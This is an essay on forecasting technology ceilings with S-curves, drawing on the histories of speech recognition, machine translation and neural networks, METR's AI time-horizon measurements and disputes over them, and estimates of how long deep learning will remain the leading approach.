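Much of this apparent ceiling, which looks like the top of an S-curve when plotted against time, came from the test itself. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected mistakes in the official transcripts and changed the scoring rules, which lowered the best research system's error to 2.3 per cent. Nearly half of the errors counted before these changes had come from the original transcripts and scoring rules.

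These scores are now out of date. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio, more than 2,000 times as much as the smaller Switchboard collection. In 2026 general-purpose AI models routinely transcribe speech in many languages, and clear English poses little difficulty. Overlapping speech, loud background noise and languages with few recordings still cause problems.

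### From word tables to neural translation

In 1988 Peter Brown and others in Jelinek's group proposed using the same mathematics for translation. To translate French into English, the program looks for the English sentence that maximizes P(French | English) × P(English). IBM estimated the first factor from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

IBM's models worked word by word. In the early 2000s researchers got better results from phrase-based systems, which learn translations for short groups of words, along with approximate rules for reordering them. Syntax-based systems added information about grammar. Researchers improved these statistical systems largely by adding hand-designed measures of translation quality and letting the computer set their weights.

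The usual automatic score, BLEU, compares a program's output with a human translation. It takes the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the human version, and combines them:

BLEU = 100 × length penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

If 60 per cent of single words and 35, 20 and 12 per cent of the longer sequences match, and the output is long enough to avoid a penalty, the score is 26.6. A good translation can score badly because it uses different words from the human one.

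Statistical translation improved quickly for a time. On one English–German test, the best system of 2007 scored 14.6 and a 2014 system scored 23.6, according to *Neural Machine Translation*, a talk by Sennrich (2016) of the University of Edinburgh. That is a gain of about 1.3 points a year. The next table uses a different test, English–German news from 2013. Edinburgh built all the systems in it except the 2015 neural system, which came from the University of Montreal.

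| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 |

This case matches Foster's diagram as closely as any so far. Phrase-based systems gained only 0.4 points a year, while neural systems started lower and passed both the phrase-based and syntax-based systems within a year. But Sennrich, who called the 2016 talk "Breaking the Performance Plateau", helped build Edinburgh's neural systems, and the plateau looks less flat when the syntax-based systems are included, since they gained 2.7 points in three years. The two neural scores, the second 5.8 points higher than the first, are also for systems from different universities.

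A neural translator of that time used one network to turn the source sentence into lists of numbers and another to produce the translation word by word while referring back to different parts of the source. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that earlier systems that learned whole translations this way had been less accurate than phrase-based ones.

Neural systems overtook statistical ones partly because researchers found a way to train them on more text. Statistical systems could learn to produce good German from any amount of German text, whereas neural systems needed sentences paired with their translations. Sennrich and colleagues created more pairs by machine-translating German news into English, then using the original German as the output. On another English–German test, Sennrich (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation*, reports scores of 24.4 for a syntax-based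 system, 23.6 for a neural system trained only on the original pairs, and 26.5 for one that also used the new pairs.

Whether phrase-based or neural translation performed better could depend on the amount of training text. In an English–Spanish experiment published in 2017, phrase-based translation scored 16.4 points and neural translation 1.6 when both systems were trained on about 400,000 words. With 24 million words, neural translation led by 25.7 to 24.7. Neural translation therefore needed enough training text to overtake phrase-based translation, and it did so later in languages with little translated text.

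### Dating the crossover in translation

An annual competition provides a better date than one university's scores. In August 2016, human judges ranked entries in 12 translation directions, making more than half a million pairwise comparisons. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) lists Edinburgh's neural system alone in first place in four directions, to and from German and Czech, and tied for first in both Romanian directions. Statistical systems won both Turkish directions, and a program based on hand-written rules ranked above all other entries in English–Russian.

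Sennrich reports that, in the same results, Edinburgh's neural system was best or tied for best in seven of eight translation directions. That count includes only the directions it entered and only rivals that trained solely on the supplied text. Both counts are fair, but they give different impressions of how complete the crossover was.

In English–German translation, one rule-based system had a BLEU score of 23.4, six points below an online statistical system, but human judges ranked the two about equal. A graph of BLEU scores would therefore have shown statistical systems overtaking rule-based ones earlier than they did.

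Neural systems also improved some qualities before others. For translation into English, Edinburgh's system scored 13 per cent higher than a leading online service on fluency, but only 1 per cent higher on preserving meaning. It was worse than the service at preserving meaning when translating from Romanian and Russian.

Adoption was quick after that. In *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016) compared neural and phrase-based translation in 30 language directions using United Nations documents. They found neural translation at least as good in nearly all of them and judged it fast enough for practical use. Google began replacing its phrase-based service the same autumn. For languages with ample training data, 2016 is a reasonable date for the crossover.

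In the competition's 2024 round, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. As of 2026, such models set the standard for widely used languages, but long documents, literary style and languages with little text are harder. These models are still neural networks, so the change came within the approach that won in 2016.

### A successor that lost for decades

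Neural networks are older than statistical translation and nearly as old as electronic computers. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Around 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added a way to learn the weights from examples and called the result a perceptron. The hardware version had 400 light sensors and used electric motors to turn the dials that set the weights.

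In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights could do. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights a and b and threshold t, it needs

a > t, b > t, 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t

The first two conditions make a + b greater than 2t, and since t is not negative, a + b is also greater than t. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work.

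A second layer solves the problem. One neuron can detect "at least one input" and another "both inputs", and a third can switch on when the first is on and the second is off. The middle layer was hard to train because the examples give the correct final answer but not what each neuron in that layer should output.

*La revanche des neurones* (*Neurons spike back*), a history of the field by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), describes the 1969 book as an excommunication. It cites an estimate that a small circle of symbolic researchers received 75 per cent of the AI research money from ARPA, DARPA's predecessor, and the US Air Force between 1964 and 1974. It also reports that neural-network research lost its funding after Rosenblatt died in 1971. Neural networks therefore failed partly because of a real technical limit and partly because few researchers had the funding to overcome it.

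Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, supplied the missing training method. It works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, then changes every weight slightly:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.02, the ratio of error change to weight change is 2, and a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight by 0.2. Backpropagation finds this ratio for every weight in a single backward pass, whereas testing a million weights one at a time would take a million runs of the network. Several people had already worked out versions of backpropagation, one as early as 1970.

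In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, and banks later used the method to read cheques. Neural networks were used where their weaknesses mattered least, as early steamers had been on rivers.

Neural networks then lost ground again, this time to support vector machines. Introduced in 1992, these separate examples into classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin. They worked very well on small datasets, and their training problem is convex, so it has a single lowest level of error that a computer can reliably find. A neural network's error has many low points, and training may stop at a poor one. Cardon and colleagues report that from 1995 to 2007 conferences rejected papers on neural networks and institutional support was scarce. One computer-vision researcher told them that only about five laboratories in the world could get the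 networks to work.

The same researcher remembered LeCun answering at the time that there was not enough data. LeCun was largely right. The web later supplied millions of pictures and billions of sentences. At the rates Nordhaus estimated, computation also became about 100,000 times cheaper between 1989 and 2006, and graphics chips then made neural network calculations cheaper still. In 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet competition in image recognition. According to the same researcher, LeCun said then that such networks were exactly the same as those of the 1980s. The basic design was indeed old, but training methods had also improved.

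The S-curve leaves out most of this history. Foster's horizontal axis measures effort put into a technology, which excludes people who bought graphics cards to play games or posted photographs online, since they were not trying to improve neural networks. If performance were plotted against the effort of neural-network researchers, it would stay low for decades and then rise sharply, even though the researchers had not suddenly become more productive. The curve also doesn't show that researchers were shut out of funding and journals, which reduced their effort without changing what the technology could eventually do.

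Minsky and Papert's criticism was technically correct, but it proved a poor guide to how far neural networks could improve because it applied only to those with one layer. Similarly, the 1978 limit on optical lithography applied only to the lenses and resists of the time.

### How research moved between methods

Three counts of papers trace the changes, each with a different limitation. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, applied Kuhn's idea that a new paradigm brings a new vocabulary. They used about 12,500 papers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. Their program treated each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together, then calculated each topic's yearly share from 1978 to 2006.

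Probabilistic models began to become more common around 1988. Of the ten 1988 papers that best matched the new methods, six were about speech or by people who had published on it, including Brown's group at IBM. This suggests that speech researchers brought statistical methods into the study of written language. Statistical translation later replaced the older kind, while work on meaning declined sharply until 2001.

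With this method, a topic can appear to rise because of which venues the collection includes, rather than because researchers' ideas changed. Speech recognition spikes sharply from 1989 to 1994, the same years that the collection includes a DARPA workshop on speech. Hall and colleagues also chose many of the topics by hand.

Cardon and colleagues compared 106,278 papers on neural networks with 65,522 on symbolic AI, weighing each group by how often later papers cited it. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks led clearly from the mid-1990s. The later lead is odd because, by Cardon and colleagues' own account, conferences were rejecting neural network papers in those years. One reason is probably that the search terms for both groups omit hidden Markov models and support vector machines, so the methods that were beating neural networks do not appear on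 the graph. The search also includes papers by engineers and scientists in other fields who used neural networks as a tool.

In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, the journalist Karen Hao (2019) counted words in the abstracts of these papers, which came from the artificial-intelligence section of arXiv. Hao found that "logic", "constraint" and "rule" had given way to "data", "network" and "performance" by the early 2000s, and that neural networks overtook other forms of machine learning in the 2010s. Hao acknowledges that the section goes back only to 1993 and holds a fraction of the field's work.

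Hao also suggested that a different technique had dominated each decade since the 1950s, so deep learning might lose its place in the 2020s. The count includes almost no papers from the first four of those decades, so it cannot support that part of the pattern. So far the forecast has been wrong. TechTarget (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review, which published Hao's article, now suggests that large language models may be followed by more large language models.

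### Falling returns or new resources?

Hao argues that researchers moved from rules to learning because of falling returns, as useful systems needed too many rules. That fits XCON and probably explains why many researchers were ready to switch by 1990, but it does not explain why they had an alternative. Jelinek's group started working on speech recognition in the 1970s, before the boom in expert systems, and statistical translation became practical once large bilingual texts were available in electronic form.

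The move to neural networks followed a similar order. Their supporters had been working on them since the 1980s, whether or not HMMs and phrase-based translation were still improving. Data and computing power determined when the networks began to outperform these established methods. Slower progress with the older methods may have made other researchers more willing to try neural networks, but a 29 per cent fall in errors on the same recordings would probably have persuaded speech researchers at any time.

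Speech recognition and translation are not independent cases. The IBM group that did much of the work on speech also developed statistical translation, and the neural systems for both relied on the same training methods and graphics chips.

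## Forecasting a ceiling from a fitted curve: from US population to AI time horizons

A forecaster can fit a logistic curve to a long series of dated scores, such as those for speech recognition or translation, and read off the ceiling. The fit nearly always produces a number, but the number means very little if the data come from well below the inflection point, because that part of a logistic curve is almost exponential and an exponential has no ceiling.

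### Two ceilings for the same early data

Far below its ceiling L, a logistic curve plotted against time t, with its inflection point at t0, is approximately

P ≈ L × e^(−k × t0) × e^(k × t)

A forecaster can estimate the growth rate, k, and the starting level, L × e^(−k × t0), from early data. But these two estimates don't determine the ceiling, L, and the inflection point, t0, separately. A much higher ceiling with a somewhat later inflection point gives the same starting level and fits about as well.

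The table follows two technologies that both start at a performance of 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 2.7% |
| 6 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 18% |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 46% |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 72% |

After five years, performance has grown about 31-fold, and the two curves are still within 3 per cent of each other. If a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, as AI measurements often can, no single measurement will be enough to tell the curves apart even in year ten, when the lower curve has already passed its inflection point.

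The date of the slowdown is easier to forecast than the height of the ceiling. A ceiling ten times higher is only 3.3 doublings further away, so the two inflection points come after about 10.0 and 13.3 years.

### The ceiling on the American population

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, of Johns Hopkins University, fitted a logistic curve to US census populations from 1790 to 1910 and estimated a ceiling of about 197 million. The curve's inflection point fell in 1914, so the data covered almost its entire lower half, which is more than most technology forecasters have.

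| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |
| 2020 | 190 | 331 |

By 1950, thirty years of evidence supported the forecast. But the baby boom was already under way, and immigration later increased. The population passed the predicted ceiling in the late 1960s and was 68 per cent above it by 2020.

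The ceiling was always sensitive to the census figures used. Pearl and Reed's curve passes through the censuses of 1790, 1850 and 1910, which are just enough to fix its three parameters. If the 1850 census had counted 5 per cent fewer people, the same calculation would have given a ceiling of 247 million, and if it had counted 10 per cent fewer, 359 million. Applied to the censuses of 1910, 1940 and 1970, the method gives no ceiling, because population growth rose from 43 per cent in the first thirty years to 54 per cent in the next thirty.

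Pearl later accepted that a large economic change could start a second logistic curve on top of the first, as he thought industrialisation had done in Germany. This resembles a reset in technology. It also makes the theory very hard to refute, since a defender can say that any population that outgrows its ceiling has started a new curve.

One famous failure is weak evidence against a method. Sood and colleagues provided better evidence with a test on 25 technologies, in which the logistic curve did slightly worse than assuming that performance would not change. Their forecasts looked only five years ahead, though, and a ceiling is usually further off.

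### METR's time horizon

Most AI tests cannot be used to forecast a ceiling on AI capability because their scores cannot go above 100 per cent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to astronomy. The best score rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to 86.4 per cent with GPT-4 in 2023, then stalled around 90. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 93. A logistic curve would fit these scores well, but its ceiling would reflect the limit of the exam rather than a limit on AI capability.

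METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, devised a measure with no upper limit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers give each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rate each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed with 50% probability.

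To find it, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. (This is an S-curve too, but it plots success against task length. The dispute about a ceiling concerns how h has grown with the date of a model's release.)

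A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 (2019) managed tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-4 (2023) managed tasks that take them about four minutes. After enlarging its task set from 170 tasks to 228, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since the start of 2023 and 89 days since the start of 2024.

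METR fitted an exponential to this growth and gave two reasons for rejecting a logistic curve. It had seen no sign of a slowdown, and when only the left side of a logistic curve is fitted, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The two technologies in the table show that the second reason is correct, but it also means that the data can't rule out a near ceiling.

### An inflection point in June 2025

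In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that such a fit put it far in the future.

They did not state a ceiling in the text, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling must be twice the fitted horizon on that date. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released that July, had one of 109. If the fitted horizon at the inflection point was between these two values, the ceiling was between 3.1 and 3.6 hours.

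METR's larger set of tasks gives higher figures for the same period, with 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August. Doubling those figures puts the ceiling between 4.0 and 7.1 hours.

| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | METR's interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4.8 | 1.8 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger set | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger set | 12 | 5 to 66 |
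| Claude Mythos Preview, larger set | 16 or more | 8.5 to 55 |

All three of these models come from Anthropic. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. Its estimated horizon on the original tasks was already above the ceiling, but the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling, so that result alone was weak evidence against it. Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, is stronger evidence because even the bottom of its interval is above 7.1 hours, the highest ceiling that either set of tasks implies. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

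It would be unfair to call this a failed prediction, because Ge and colleagues offered a rival hypothesis, called continued exponential growth plausible, and wrote that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were. They also acknowledged that they had judged their curves only on the data used to fit them. Their curve fitted METR's horizons closely, yet new models passed its ceiling within months, which is rather good evidence that such forecasts are fragile.

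### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues got an early inflection point largely because they minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gave the early models almost no influence on the fit. METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model.

If a curve gave GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of two seconds, the estimate would be 150 times too long. With horizons measured in minutes, this would add about as much squared error as missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by five minutes, or 3 per cent. The shape of the fitted curve therefore depended on the eight models released since September 2024, only three of which came after the supposed inflection point.

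Those recent models also had the least certain horizons in absolute terms. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 28 to 94 minutes, and its interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411. A fit in minutes treats a one-minute error the same for both models. Since the uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, a fit to the logarithm of the horizon is better for judging whether exponential growth has ended.

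An employer who wants to know how much human work a model can take over may still care more about added hours than about doublings, which is a case for using minutes. But any forecast of the ceiling depends on an assumption about the errors, and the one Ge and colleagues used does not match METR's intervals.

Whether the data showed any slowdown in percentage terms depended on which models were compared. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled every 5.4 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November. If the comparison starts with o3, which came out less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time is 8.1 months, slower than the long-run trend. From o3 to Opus 4.5, which came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it is 4.5 months.

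### A product of sigmoids

Ge and colleagues' other model deserves more attention, because it explains how growth could look exponential and then stop. It divides a model's ability into two parts. One is the base model, which learns from a vast amount of text. The other is reasoning, meaning extra training to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

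horizon = a × base × (1 + b × reasoning)

"Base" and "reasoning" are logistic curves plotted against release date, and a and b are constants. The bracket equals 1 for models without reasoning. The fitted base curve has its inflection point at 21 November 2024, and the fitted reasoning curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2026.

They also proved a theorem about a simpler case, in which performance is the product of several identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The growth rate of such a product is the sum of what each part still has left:

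growth rate = (1 − s1) + (1 − s2) + … + (1 − sn)

where s1 is the fraction of its own ceiling that the first part has reached, and so on. With three parts the rate starts near 3, drops to about 2 when the first part matures, then to 1, and finally to almost nothing. On a logarithmic chart the line is straight only until the first inflection point and then bends steadily downwards. METR's chart did the opposite and became steeper after 2023.

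The version fitted to METR's data can avoid this problem, because reasoning contributes nothing until somebody invents it. Suppose a breakthrough arrives every year and each eventually multiplies the horizon by eight. The horizon then doubles every four months on average for as long as the breakthroughs keep coming. If the fifth is the last, growth stops soon afterwards, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier chart. Kurzweil's envelope curve for computing also depends on the spacing between successive devices.

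Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the multiplication is an assumption, though it is a sensible one, since reasoning is of little use to a weak base model. The fit provides weaker support. Based on their mean squared errors, the typical error is about 14 minutes for this model and 18 for METR's exponential, but this model has more adjustable parameters. The single logistic curve had a typical error of only about 5 minutes, yet its implied ceiling soon proved too low.

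Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, offers some support for dividing progress into parts. It found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers had deliberately focused on these subjects when training models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and so suits subjects where computers can check answers automatically. This fits the idea that one identifiable ingredient had recently been driving much of the growth.

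### Measurements after July 2026

The product model stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while the trend keeps rising. Nobody could tell the two apart when the paper appeared in February. METR published its next large set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets.

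The exponential growth had continued after July instead of reaching a plateau. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The old exponential also forecast poorly. Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) calculated that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra had raised this to a median forecast of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6, that forecast already seemed much too conservative. METR's November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, was near the top of Cotra's range with a month of the year left.

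These results count against the product model as fitted, with two parts and the second flattening in 2026, but they do not refute the general idea. Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if there was no other major breakthrough, and a defender could say that 2026 brought one. Because they did not specify what would count as a breakthrough, almost any growth can be made to fit the model afterward, much as Pearl's theory could be made to fit by adding curves. A better test would name the parts in advance and measure each separately, for example by continuing to test base models without reasoning.

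### Uncertain levels, steadier growth

A ceiling is a level of performance, which is the least reliable part of METR's measurements. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

METR's March 2026 analysis of that model shows why. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and raised the estimated time horizon. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the estimate to just over 7 hours.

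Human times are also uncertain. For tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions, METR relied on estimates, about 80 per cent of which fall within a factor of four of the true time. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest tend to be those whose times were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR's analysis could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent.

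The estimated growth rate is much more robust than the fitted ceiling. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but multiplying every horizon by the same factor changes only the fitted ceiling, not the doubling time. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and the doubling time wrong.

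In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the scale itself in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, and their estimates predicted success on withheld tasks better than the standard estimates did.

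Difficulty barely rose between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian objected to reading equal distances on the chart as equal gains in ability, but they did not dispute that the horizon had grown exponentially.

This matters for any forecast of an inflection point, because changing the vertical scale can move it. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the first reasoning models passed 30 minutes near the end of 2024, so about three of the doublings in between reflected only small increases in difficulty. Measured by difficulty, progress would look slower before 2025 and faster during 2025, when Ge and colleagues' curve began to flatten.

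METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included tasks requiring judgment, such as designing new AI tests for METR. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Faisal adds that a year earlier the staff had rated every model clearly below the required standard, but now rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a curve of any shape.

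Horizons on everyday work are also much shorter. Faisal describes calculations that the investor Ramez Naam made from internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the horizon for an 80 per cent chance of success on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

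## How long the present approach to AI may last

Forecasters have not yet found a ceiling for AI by fitting curves, but they can also ask how long an approach to AI usually lasts. The present approach is deep learning, which became the leading one after a deep neural network won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Forecasters can estimate how much longer deep learning will last from the number of past changes of approach, its age, or the research effort it has absorbed, and their estimates range from under a year to more than forty years.

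### Two changes in seventy years

Since 1956 AI has changed its main approach twice, from symbolic methods to statistical learning around 1990 and then to deep learning in 2012. If such changes arrive at random, as in a Poisson process, and at the average rate of those 70 years, the chance of another within five years is

1 − e^(−5 × 2/70) = 13 per cent

Two events are very little evidence about a rate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate gives a range of 2 to 40 per cent around the 13 per cent. The rate has probably also risen, since far more people look for new methods now than in 1956.

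The estimate also depends on what counts as a change. Most large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, which relates each word in a passage directly to the others. If the transformer counts as a new paradigm, there have been three changes and the chance rises to 19 per cent. If the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced in 2024 counts too, the chance rises to 25 per cent.

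Both look like steps along one trajectory by Dosi's definition, because engineers still train neural networks by backpropagation on similar chips. Reasoning training is the more plausible candidate for a new paradigm, since it rewards a model for correct answers, whereas earlier training mostly taught models to imitate text. Ge and colleagues treat it as a separate technology that took over when enlarging base models became too expensive.

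Newer data suggest that base models kept improving. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in reply to a similar chart from OpenAI. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reasoning training, has fallen over time at both companies. This suggests that reasoning training extended the older method without replacing it. However, a chart of loss over time does not show how much effort each reduction took, so returns to effort may still have fallen.

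### An estimate from age alone

In 1993 the American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how much longer something will last using only its age. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If there was nothing special about the date of his visit, there was a 50 per cent chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. In that case the Wall would last for another third of its age to three times its age, or 2.7 to 24 years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

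Deep learning is 14 years old, so by the same argument it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting between about 5 and 42 more years. The chance that something of age A ends within the next T years is T / (A + T). For deep learning over the next five years, this is 5/19, or 26 per cent, which is twice the estimate from the arrival rate.

| Latest change counted | Changes since 1956 | Chance of another in 5 years, from arrival rate | Age of present approach (years) | Chance it ends in 5 years, from age | Middle-half range (more years) |
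|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2012 | 2 | 13% | 14 | 26% | 5 to 42 |
| Transformers, 2017 | 3 | 19% | 9 | 36% | 3 to 27 |
| Reasoning training, 2024 | 4 | 25% | 2 | 71% | 0.7 to 6 |

The same decision about what to count changes Gott's estimate much more than it changes the arrival rate. If the present approach began with reasoning training, it is so new that the formula gives a 71 per cent chance it will be gone by the end of 2031.

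At 14 years old, symbolic AI had about 20 years left and statistical learning had about eight, both within the range. Discrete transistors led in computing for only three years after reaching that age.

The main weakness of Gott's formula here is that it assumes the question comes at a random moment, when in fact people ask it when an approach is doing spectacularly well or seems to be in trouble. The formula also gives a longer expected future to an approach that has already lasted longer, but an approach that researchers are gradually using up has less left each year.

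### A clock that counts effort

If researchers exhaust an approach by working on it, effort should be a better clock than the calendar. Suppose they will reach the end once they have put in m times the effort they have spent so far. If cumulative effort grows exponentially at a rate g, it reaches that level after T years, where e^(g × T) = m. Therefore

years left = ln(m) / g

The value of g is 0.69 when effort doubles every year and 2.77 when it doubles every three months. The last column of the table shows what happens if effort has doubled every year until now but stays at its current yearly level from here on.

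| m | Effort doubles every year | Effort doubles every three months | Effort stops growing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 3 months | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 10 months | 13 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 20 months | 143 years |

The last column matters because spending cannot keep doubling for long. Ten more annual doublings would take it to about 1,000 times its present level. If budgets levelled off instead, an approach on course to run out in about three years could last 13, though its ceiling would be no higher.

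Nobody knows m, the ratio of the total effort people will ever put into deep learning to the effort so far. One could estimate it with Gott's argument, by assuming that today is a random point in that total. There is then a 50% chance that m is between 1.33 and 4. If effort doubles every year, that leaves between five months and two years, compared with 5 to 42 years if the same argument is applied to time instead of effort.

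This version has a poor record. If effort has doubled every year since 2012, the forecast would have been the same each year. In 2016, it would have given deep learning only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting through the next ten doublings, which it did. It seems more honest to leave m as an unknown.

### How fast effort is growing

Researchers can at least try to measure the growth rate, unlike m. Christensen used revenue as a proxy for effort in disk drives, and similar figures exist for AI. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had grown at an annualised rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Revenue has probably grown faster than research, because these companies were spending investors' money on research long before they had many customers.

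A second proxy is the work that AI itself does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI shared the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

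By this estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none entirely by itself.

The total amount of work may have grown far more slowly than Claude's share of it. If Anthropic's staff led the same amount of work in both months, and Claude's work came on top of that, the total grew by only about a third in six months, a pace at which it would double about every 14 months. This estimate leaves out any speed-up in the work that people still lead, and it relies on Claude's rating of its own contribution.

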